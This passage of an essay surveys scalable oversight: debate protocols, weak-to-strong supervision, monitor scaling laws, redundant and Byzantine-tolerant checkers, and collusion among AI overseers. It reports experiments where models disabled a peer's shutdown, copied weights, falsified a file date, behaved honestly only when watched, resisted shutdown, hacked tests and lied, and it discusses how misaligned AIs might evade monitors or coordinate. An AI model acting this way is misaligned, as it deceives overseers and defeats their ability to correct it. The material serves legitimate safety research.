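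*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restores the saving by changing the second system's task. The prover still breaks its claim into subclaims, but the estimator now gives a probability for each instead of having to say which one is false. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues inside that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge. The prover gains only if it is right about the direction of the error.

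In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a one in ten chance of containing a factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a range without one. The estimate for that range is wrong by only a tenth, and if the prover splits the range into ten and picks again, the next error is about a hundredth, so the prover earns almost nothing. The estimator has defeated the argument without finding the flaw, because the prover can't show that the estimator's probabilities are unreasonable.

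The proof shows that an honest estimator can do this on average against any dishonest prover, using what Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as computational effort comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of those studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument in which twenty steps must all be correct has a ρ of 20 and is much more fragile.

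If the only available arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Rejecting a true claim is usually safer than accepting a false one, but a defender using the protocol might reject a correct emergency plan because nobody could give a stable argument for it.

"Comparable" effort can also be very large. With a ρ of 4 and a debate five levels deep, the theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of only 1/4⁶, or about one part in 4,000. To tell honesty from dishonesty, the estimator has to keep a dishonest prover's gains below that. The computation in the theorem grows with the square of this precision, a factor of about 17 million here, and exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level. The theorem is therefore better evidence that obfuscation has a remedy in principle than that this remedy is practical.

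The July 2026 version of the work also corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability incorrectly. Specialists at first missed this error, even in a proof about reliable checking, but three of the work's six authors later found and fixed it.

Such a theorem would be one part of a larger argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI research agent that might sabotage work inside an AI company. To show that the agent is safe, developers would need to establish that it has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the setting tolerates some errors. The last condition is reasonable for much research, because other people can repeat an experiment, but much less so for a defender that has to recognise one engineered pathogen.

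### What weak judges have achieved

Experiments on debate have mostly compared it with consultancy, in which a single strong model argues for an answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models argue about science-fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. Each question had two possible answers, and a tool confirmed whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. Judges were right this often:

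| Help the judge received | AI judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Selecting the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness made the AI judges more accurate, while doing the same for a lone consultant made them less accurate. Both results favour debate, since a more capable system will presumably be more persuasive. But the debaters' advantage over the judges was that they had read the story, and the judges could rely on genuine quotations from it. A quotation tool cannot offset the advantage of an AI that reasons better than its judge.

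*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison between debate and consultancy to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science, with judge models that were mostly weaker than the debaters. Debate again beat consultancy. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was at most slightly better than letting the judge answer alone. The weakest judge did worse with a debate than without one.

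The most useful finding for a defender comes from experiments in which a strong model chose which answer to argue for. A judge who heard only that model tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the model, the judge noticed wrong answers much more often but also rejected some right ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, which has no critic, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. One of these judges, Gemini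 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles by itself, while the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent.

The other two pairings gained nothing from the critic, which was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These judges also checked the solution much less often once the critic had given its opinion, which they treated as testimony. Adding a weak defender to safeguards is therefore dangerous, because people might stop checking things themselves. Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

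They also found that later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and that a single critique gave most of the benefit. Kenton and his co-authors had likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. In theory, debate gets its power from narrowing a disagreement over many rounds. The experiments so far mostly show that a second opinion is useful, which is encouraging but a much smaller claim.

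*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that the weakest judge in one comparison did 6.3 per cent better on average when two advisers worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, while two stronger judges did slightly worse. A very weak judge may find an agreed explanation easier to follow. But this format relies on honest advisers, since two dishonest ones could agree on a falsehood.

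*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85 to 79 per cent, before adjusting for the judges' prior beliefs. The decrease fell just short of statistical significance. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review from September 2026, still describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical and says it is too early to rank oversight methods for AI agents in practical use.

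### Weak teachers and strong students

A weaker system can also supervise a stronger one by teaching it. The hope is that the stronger system can already do the intended task, and that training will bring out this ability without teaching it the weaker system's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training a small model on correct answers, using it to label new examples, and training a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They compared the result with a copy of the larger model trained on correct answers.

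Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the weak teaching recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the copy with correct answers 90, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered around half of the gap when its teacher was a model of about GPT-2's ability. Rewarding GPT-4 during training for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted its teacher's, raised this to nearly 80 per cent. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. Results were worst on the task closest to alignment, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. There the student usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap, and almost never more than 20.

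Burns and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback alone will probably work poorly for superhuman systems. They add that their experiment may have been too easy, because GPT-4 had already been trained on a lot of human writing about the tasks, whereas a superhuman system's most important knowledge might not resemble anything people have written. Future systems may also be very good at predicting what people will say, which would make their supervisors' errors easier to learn. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical bounds in which the main limits come from the weak teacher and the training objective, and warns that training the student too long makes it copy the teacher's errors.

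None of this involved a student trying to mislead its teacher. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes a worry called "weak-to-strong deception", in which a strong model behaves as its supervisor expects only where the supervisor can judge it. According to *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026), how often this happens depends partly on how developers trained the weak model, because that training affects where the weak model is uncertain. Developers could therefore reduce the problem by improving the supervisor, but they would first have to find out where it is uncertain, and it may also be wrong where it is confident.

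### How success falls as the gap grows

A defender that can supervise a slightly stronger system may be useless against a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how fast oversight gets worse. They had language models of different abilities play games between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. Both receive Elo ratings like those of chess players. If the Guard's rating in a game is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

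p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven, and one rated 800 points below wins about one in a hundred.

But a lead in general ability doesn't always produce an equal lead in a particular game. In the debate game, where the judge is the Guard, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In a game about faults hidden in code, more capable models improved faster at planting faults than at finding them, mainly because more of their altered programs worked, not because the faults were harder to spot. People can therefore improve the chances of successful oversight by choosing methods in which intelligence helps the overseer more than the system it oversees.

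From these results, Engels and his co-authors estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability, allowing for intermediate systems where these help:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden faults in programs | 10.0% |
| A simulated escape from an AI company | 9.4% |

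The figure for debate looks much better than it is, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. All four rates fall further as the gap grows.

These numbers shouldn't be read as forecasts, because the games are simple, the models were pretending to misbehave at the researchers' request, and escaping in a story is different from escaping in reality. Engels and colleagues also start with a Guard that people already trust, so they estimate only whether a loyal but weaker defender would succeed. The case for its loyalty still has to come from its record, its tests and its limited ability to deceive.

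### When an attack takes many steps

A defender that misses most suspicious actions can still stop an attack that needs several of them. Suppose a misaligned system has to take ten suspicious steps, and a weak checker has a 30 per cent chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that it misses all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. But if the system can choose steps that the checker catches only 3 per cent of the time, the chance that it misses all ten rises to 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent.

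The first figure is also too optimistic if the checker's misses have a common cause. Suppose it always catches three kinds of attack in ten and never catches the other seven. It still catches 30 per cent of suspicious steps on average, but 70 per cent of attacks now escape, however many steps they take. Developers therefore need to test a checker against whole attacks by an opponent that is trying to get through, as well as on single steps.

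The catch rate may also change from one generation of AI to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged reduced monitorability, meaning overseers find it harder to tell what a system is doing.

False alarms also limit the rate. If a checker wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless steps and the system takes 100,000 steps a day, people have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms a day. They will probably make the checker less sensitive, so it will miss more real attacks.

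People can set a minimum catch rate by closely examining a random sample of steps. If they examine 5 per cent of steps and the system can't tell which, it can't avoid examination by choosing its steps carefully. Adding this to a checker that catches 3 per cent of harmful steps reduces the chance of escape over ten steps from 74 to about 44 per cent. Examining 20 per cent would reduce it to about 8 per cent but take four times the human labour. The calculation assumes that people recognise a harmful step when they study it, which is reasonable for a program that copies itself to an outside computer but doubtful for a subtle flaw in a research result.

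## Several defenders checking one another

The hospital group could also have three older AIs, each from a different developer, read every change to its ventilator software. None of them would need to be very reliable, so long as they seldom missed the same fault. Engineers have built dependable machines from less reliable parts for decades, and the mathematics shows how reliable the parts must be and what they must not have in common.

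### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, published 1956), John von Neumann worked out how to get dependable results from a circuit when any component may give a wrong output. In his model, as Gács (1986) describes it, each component fails with some constant probability.

The simplest remedy is a vote. Suppose a component is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If three copies vote, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies are, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. But the component that counts the votes can fail too. If it is wrong with probability ε, and each copy with probability p, the result is wrong with probability

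p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

If ε is 1 per cent, repeated voting keeps the error rate just above 1 per cent, however long the computation runs. If ε is above one in six, errors build up until the signal is no more reliable than a coin toss.

To get below the error rate of a single component, von Neumann sent each signal along a bundle of wires and used many small votes to correct errors in the bundle after every step. If each wire in a bundle of eleven is independently wrong 5 per cent of the time, a majority are wrong at the same time only about six times in a million. According to the summary of the result in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018), designers can drive the probability of error to zero with enough redundancy.

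However, redundancy can't make up for parts that are too unreliable. The neuroscientist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his own findings because he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

Error-correcting codes do a similar job for stored data with much less redundancy. In a Hamming code, each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks gives its position. Since r check bits have 2ʳ possible patterns, seven are enough to locate an error in a word of 64 data bits, and an eighth makes it possible to detect two flipped bits. Keeping three copies of the word would take 128 extra bits.

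An error-correcting code works because its designer chooses the valid bit patterns in advance, so that a small error always produces an invalid one. Nobody can list the valid behaviours of an AI system in the same way, because a dishonest answer may look exactly like an honest one.

### What three checkers have in common

Suppose each of the hospital's three AIs misses 10 per cent of attacks, independently of the others. All three miss the same attack with probability 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance of a common-cause failure, a single fault or mistake that makes several systems fail together. The chance that an attack gets through is then

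0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1 per cent

which is about fifty times higher. A fourth checker lowers this only to 5.01 per cent, and no number of further checkers brings it below 5. The hospital would do better to spend the money on finding the shared weakness. A misaligned AI would be looking for it as well, and once it had found the weakness, it could use it every time.

Extra checkers also produce extra false alarms. If each AI wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless changes, again independently, and one alarm is enough to stop a change, the hospital stops nearly 3 per cent of harmless changes. It can reduce this by requiring more alarms, but then it misses more attacks:

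| Alarms needed to stop a change | Attacks missed, independent failures | Attacks missed, with a 5% common cause | False stops per 100,000 harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.1% | 5.1% | 2,970 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 7.7% | 30 |
| All three | 27.1% | 30.7% | 0.1 |

If the failures are independent, stopping at the first alarm misses far fewer attacks than waiting for a second. With the common cause, the gap in missed attacks is proportionally much smaller, but stopping at the first alarm still produces a hundred times as many false stops.

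Language models seem to share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They do so more often if they share a developer or base architecture, and if both are accurate overall. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This is awkward for oversight because people will rely on AI checkers most when the systems are too capable for people to check.

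*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Part of the gap may come from giving weaker models an equal vote. But at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, which is more encouraging for a defender than the majority's score, provided people can recognise the right answer once a model has given it.

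*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Averaging n forecasters whose errors have correlation r reduces the error as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so these three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation probably overstates how far the models share flaws, because even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors. If two of them give an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, both have the same error, although neither made a mistake.

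Using several copies of one model saves money but gives up most of the independence between defenders. Asking a model to check its own work may be worse. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), a study of AI monitors that judge their own work too leniently, had models rate the correctness or risk of a piece of work from 0 to 10, sometimes as an unlabelled proposal and sometimes as something they had just produced. In some comparisons only the work's stated origin changed, so a different rating couldn't reflect a difference in quality. Developers can remove the label, but a copy of the model that produced the work may still overlook the same faults.

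### Liars among the checkers

Unlike a broken component, which gives a wrong answer, a misaligned one can give different wrong answers to different listeners. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, illustrates this with generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals have to agree on a plan even if others are traitors.

If one of three generals is a traitor, the two loyal ones can't be sure of agreeing on a plan. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which.

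Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the others what order he received and then follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each still see a majority for the real order. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants all end up with the same three reports and so reach the same decision. In general, tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals, so four can tolerate one traitor and seven can tolerate two. This limit applies when generals can misreport messages, and unforgeable signatures remove it.

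deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose treating misbehaving AI systems as traitors of this kind and using agreement protocols to keep the whole system reliable. This makes sense if most of the systems are sound. If each of ten AIs has an independent 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, more than three are misaligned only about 1.3 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, at least seven are aligned about once in 110,000 times. Most of the alignment problem has to be solved before the protocol is of much use.

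Such protocols also guarantee only that the honest AIs agree, not that their decision is correct. Honest AIs can all mistakenly judge a dangerous change to be safe.

An alarm can work with far fewer honest AIs than a vote needs. If nine misaligned AIs approve a ventilator's software and one honest AI shows people an input that makes the ventilator exceed the safe pressure, people can test the input themselves without trusting the AI that found it or knowing how many of the others are honest. The nine could try to bury the real alarm under false ones, but each false alarm would make them less credible. This only works for faults that people can confirm, which excludes much of what a superintelligence might do.

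### The corrupted compiler

Computer security has a well-known case in which the checking tools themselves can't be trusted. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into the binary code that a machine runs. In "Reflections on Trusting Trust" (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the operating system Unix, described how to hide an attack in a compiler:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret password that lets the attacker in.
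2. The attacker makes the compiler also recognise its own source code, and add both changes whenever it translates a new version of itself.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, keeps the corrupted binary and deletes the changes from the source.

Anyone who reads the source now finds nothing wrong. If they recompile it, they have to use the corrupted binary, which puts both changes back. A new tool to detect the attack may not help either, because the same compiler would compile it. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code unless they created all of it themselves. This is close to the circularity objection, with a compiler instead of an AI.

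*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes how to detect Thompson's attack using a second compiler. An engineer first uses the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's clean source. The resulting binary should do the same job as the suspect one, although its machine code differs because the two compilers generate code differently. The engineer then uses this new binary to compile the clean source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and originally compiled itself, the final binary should match it bit for bit, because both were compiled from the same source by programs that do the same job. If Thompson's attack is present, the binaries differ.

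The second compiler can be slow and have faults, and it can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test. To escape detection, the attacker would have to put a matching attack into every compiler that a suspicious engineer might use. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the widely used GNU C compiler. The method shows only that a binary matches its source, so people still have to check the source for attacks written there openly.

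*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), Wheeler's shorter account, cites a 1974 security evaluation of the Multics operating system alongside Thompson's lecture. So the problem was known for decades before anyone had a general remedy, even though compilers are far simpler than AI systems.

Thompson's attack has a close counterpart in AI. A misaligned system that helps train its successor could pass on its goals without altering the training code or the written specification. Wheeler's remedy doesn't transfer directly, because a trained network has no readable source that it should match exactly. Even two training runs that nobody has tampered with can produce different networks if they start from different random numbers, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

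The remedy works better for tasks with one right answer. For example, two AIs from different developers can each calculate the dose that a medical pump should deliver, and people can investigate if the answers differ. As with the second compiler, neither AI has to be aligned in general, as long as they don't share a corruption. This answers the circularity objection, though the developers have to know where a shared corruption might come from. In the exchange under Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, Demski noted that contaminated training data has already made one AI act like another.

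### An overseer with one button

One reader who defended error correction in the comments on *Godzilla Strategies* had a company that sells storage systems that detect and repair hardware faults. He proposed giving the overseeing AI only one possible output, a signal that makes a simple machine switch the other AI off, so that the overseer couldn't do any other damage itself. He compared this to cutting off Godzilla's limbs and tying his open jaws around Mega-Godzilla's neck.

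He argued that if the overseer misses an attack, people are no worse off than they would be without an overseer. If it catches one, they can study what went wrong. He also suggested combining several overseers, so that the switch operates if one gives a strong warning or several give weaker ones. People could add hundreds of weak safeguards, such as tools that search a developing network for parts that work out how to find security holes or how quickly poisons kill people.

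He admitted that people might overestimate the protection and take more risks. If the overseers raised the alarm often, retraining the new AI might also teach it to avoid detection.

The single button largely meets Wentworth's condition that a safeguard must not cause failures of its own. It works best where switching a system off is safe. If the system is running a hospital's ventilators or defending a country's power grid during an attack, a misaligned overseer could do great harm by pressing the button.

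Wentworth's main reply was that the overseers' failures would be highly correlated. The reader, who had expected a reply like this, hoped that with enough safeguards the main remaining danger would be an AI that had guessed what they were and was deliberately avoiding them, and that people could then try to detect this strategic thinking. Wentworth conceded that he would be much more optimistic about having one AI oversee another if there were a theory of alignment as solid as information theory. Measurements of how strongly such safeguards' failures correlate would settle much of the dispute, but neither side had any.

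### Competing for human approval

Shulman argued that weaker parties do better when stronger ones compete for their approval. This is another reason to use several AIs, and it doesn't assume that any of them is aligned. He noted that small states get better treatment when several superpowers want them as allies, and that people learn more truth from scientists who can refute one another than from an intellectual monopoly. If people hold something that could help one of the AIs win, they can back the more helpful AI, then choose again among its successors.

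Wentworth answered that in a fight between monsters, humanity is "like an annoying fly buzzing around". Humanity's help might give one side a slight advantage, but that side would lose more by trying not to step on people.

Shulman's argument is strongest inside a laboratory, where people control the computers and decide which systems to train further. They can reward an AI as soon as it exposes a fault in another AI's work, so they don't have to promise it a future reward. Wentworth's reply is strongest once AIs can earn money, obtain computers and copy themselves without permission, so competition between the AIs has to produce something useful before then, such as better tests for alignment.

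### Whether misaligned AIs would join forces

Competition also stops helping if the AI systems meant to check one another collude, meaning they cooperate against the people relying on them. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that playing AIs off against each other will stop working once they are clever enough to coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. They could then behave like a single agent, and people couldn't take part because they can't reliably reason about that code. On this view, using AIs with different goals gives no protection, since they can compromise.

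Finnveden made a similar point in the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply. He thinks that if there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they will probably be motivated and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils.

A commenter called GideonF doubted this, arguing that one of three misaligned AIs might do better by helping humanity defeat the other two in return for, say, 80 per cent of all future resources than by conspiring with them for a third. On these figures, the AI should side with humanity if it is at least 42 per cent as likely to receive its share that way as by conspiring. Finnveden agreed that collusion wasn't certain, but thought humanity was unlikely to make such an offer credibly. Ruthenis objected that people couldn't enforce the deal or verify that the AI meant to keep it, so the AI would betray them as soon as they stopped being useful.

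Aligned AIs might find it easier to cooperate than misaligned ones. *Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy* suggests that a few aligned AGIs could overcome a larger number of unaligned ones, because the aligned ones all work toward the same goal while the others pursue different goals. This is plausible if bargaining is slow or risky. The advantage largely disappears if superintelligences can quickly agree on a split and trust each other to keep to it.

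Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can readily avoid collusion among AI systems that answer questions. A deception that needs many participants is fragile, because one honest answer can expose the rest. Developers can make it more fragile by using systems with different knowledge and tasks, giving them no memory of earlier rounds and no way to exchange messages, and rewarding them for finding faults in each other's answers. A system considering collusion then has little way of knowing whether the others will take part.

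Diversity among the defenders protects against collusion as well as ordinary mistakes. If each of ten systems would stay silent about a flaw with probability 0.9, and they decide independently, all ten stay silent about 35 per cent of the time. If they are copies that always reach the same decision, the figure is 90 per cent, even if they never communicate. Wentworth lists this kind of agreement without communication among the failures that alignment researchers already discuss.

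Drexler's conditions are realistic for checking a research result, but less so for defending a country, where the defenders have to share information and remember earlier events. Isolation is also hard to maintain. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* notes that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had built a message board without permission and taken unauthorised actions to help one another.

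### Whether models protect one another

Researchers have begun to test what an AI does when an honest report would harm another AI. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that computer scientists at Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz placed seven leading models in a fictional company. The tested model, called the critic, had to grade another model's work or manage the server that held its weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. The other model would be shut down if the critic did its job faithfully, and nobody told the critic to prevent this.

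In one task, the critic had to summarise a year of financial data for the other model and assign a grade. The data showed steady losses, which warranted a C, the grade that meant shutdown. In another, the critic had to move only files from 2025 or later off a server that was about to close. The other model's weights dated from 2024, so the instruction excluded them. The researchers also varied the history between the two models, from a cooperative partnership with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 to a hostile one with a score of 2.1.

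All seven models protected the other model to some degree, even after a bad relationship, and more so after a good one. With a trusted partner, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights to another server in up to 97 per cent of trials, and in one case changed a file's date so that the file qualified for the move. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. An open refusal is much less dangerous in a checker, because people know they haven't received an honest grade.

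Kahn also describes a Google DeepMind finding that earlier cases of models scheming to save themselves came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the models' goals. Without such language, the scheming almost vanished. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, said that her team's prompts contained no such language. However, the fictional company was called OpenBrain, like the company in *AI 2027*. Some of the models may have recognised the setting and acted out a familiar story. Role-playing is among the explanations the researchers consider.

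*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main experiments on five models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had changed the model. A developer that tested this model as a checker in the spring couldn't have relied on the result by the summer.

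The most informative part of the replication replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, the critics protected the human about as much as they had the AI. This counts against the idea that the models were loyal to other AIs specifically. They may have learned to avoid harming anyone they work with and applied this too broadly.

That explanation is less sinister than collusion, and it suggests an easy precaution. Developers could keep the checker from knowing whose work it is grading and what will happen after a low grade, much as universities mark exams anonymously. But a checker that learns the consequences some other way may still give a false grade. When Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning almost always showed that it had noticed the conflict with its instructions and found a justification.

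Further training may change the form of the behaviour more than the amount. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the combined rate of misbehaviour was 16.3 per cent after the first stage of fine-tuning and 15.1 per cent in the final version. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while the rate of behaving honestly only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. A developer who tested only for copied weights would have thought the training had worked. These results come from a single model, and larger ones may respond differently.

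A model may also respond differently to its own shutdown when it knows about another AI. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, by Yang, reports an experiment in which GPT-4o resisted being shut down 1 per cent of the time when alone and 43 per cent of the time when it knew about a peer. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2 to 83 per cent. Not all four models in the experiment reacted this way, and one of the three patterns Yang describes is full compliance. Developers can therefore look for models that make impartial checkers, but they have to test them in groups as well as alone.

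In these experiments, the other model faced shutdown because of poor results or because its server was closing. None of the experiments tested whether a critic would report a partner that was planning to attack people, as a defender would have to. A model that is lenient about poor results might still report a plot, or it might share the plotter's misalignment and join in.

Developers could also look for collusion inside the models by using probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) argues that probes' apparently strong results at detecting secret collusion are misleading, because the probes mostly detect that an agent was told to collude, not that it decided to. The study therefore adds agents that refuse the same instruction, and it separately tests a model that was trained to have the goal of colluding, so that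 no prompt mentions it. These are much better tests for a defender, since misaligned AIs that chose to work together wouldn't have received an instruction for the probe to find.

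## Using partly trusted AI to build AI that can be trusted more

These checks don't have to be good enough for a superintelligence at first. People could use an AI system that they trust a little to help align a slightly more capable one, test that system, and then use it to help align the next. This approach, called bootstrapping, answers the circularity objection because people have to align only the first system without AI help, and that system can be weak enough for them to check most of its work.

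The argument resembles a proof by induction. It needs a starting point, which is a system aligned enough to do alignment research. It also needs a step that leads from any such system to a slightly more capable successor that is also aligned enough. The circularity objection applies to the starting point, but even if people can build that first system, the step has to work every time.

### AI that sets objectives for other AI

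In 2019, LeCun suggested an early version of this idea, in which similarly powerful AI systems could set the objectives of systems too clever for people to direct. Besides the discriminator, Bengio's reply in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* gave the example of actor-critic learning, a way of training a program by reward. One part of the program, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow. Bengio explained that because the critic is biased, engineers use its prediction only as a baseline for the real reward, which makes training less noisy, and not as the actor's objective.

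In that role, a poor critic slows the actor down but doesn't give it a new goal. Similarly, a partly trusted AI is safe to use when something outside it supplies the right answer, but much less safe when its own judgement is the only standard. If an AI suggests a way to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests more often, people can count the refusals. But if it predicts that a new system would still obey people once it could overpower them, people have nothing to check the prediction against.

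LeCun expected mistakes and wanted a way to change objectives quickly when problems appeared. He pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, because the company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective and was fortunate that people could still reset it. Bootstrapping also depends on people being able to correct each new system until they have good reason to trust it.

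### Leike's research assistant

In 2022, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a less ambitious goal than solving alignment once and for all. Developers would build a "minimum viable product", the simplest AI system that could help them find better alignment techniques. A year later this became an official OpenAI project, run by a new team that Leike led with Ilya Sutskever. The podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy, human-level AI researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, all within four years.

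In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said he was optimistic partly because many tasks, including alignment research, are easier to judge than to do. If so, people can use research done by AI that they couldn't have done themselves. As with Christiano's similar claim, this depends on whether the AI was trying to do the work well and whether the work's flaws are the kind people notice.

Leike has since become more hopeful, writing in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. But he also recalls that it wasn't obvious alignment would survive the shift to large-scale reinforcement learning. Among the early models trained this way, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often hacked its test cases, o1 was frequently deceptive in evaluations, and o3 lied a lot. So a more capable generation can behave worse than people had hoped, even if its developers were competent and started from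 well-behaved models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Leike's reminder that people still have to do the work of solving the problem.

### Carlsmith's route through human-level AI

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sets out the case in more detail. He uses "alignment MVP" for AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building an aligned superintelligence with the help of an alignment MVP can't be harder than building one directly, because anyone who could build one directly could also build the MVP. It may be easier, since people might be able to build the MVP but need its help with the rest of the work.

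This is a good answer to the circularity objection because it assumes only that we can align a system of roughly expert ability. It doesn't establish how hard that would be. According to Karnofsky, Soares thinks training an AI to do important research is dangerous by default.

Carlsmith sees two ways to evaluate an automated researcher's work. People can examine the work itself, with help from other AIs. He doubts that this help will always be enough, since even with it, it seems hard to get average online crowdworkers to evaluate new string theory. People can also study how the researcher behaves on tasks they can check, and use that to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't.

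How well this works depends on the kind of research:

- In "number-go-up" research, people ask whether a measurement improved, such as a model's score on a test.
- In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a theory fits the data. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research here, and he includes mathematics.
- In conceptual research, they can do little except think about it. His comparisons are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

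He proposes to automate the empirical work first. Many AI systems could then run experiments on oversight methods, how training generalises and how to detect scheming. The results would help people decide how far to trust AI with conceptual questions. This order is sensible, but even if an AI became very good at detecting lies in experiments, people might still be unable to tell whether its theory of a superintelligence's motives was right.

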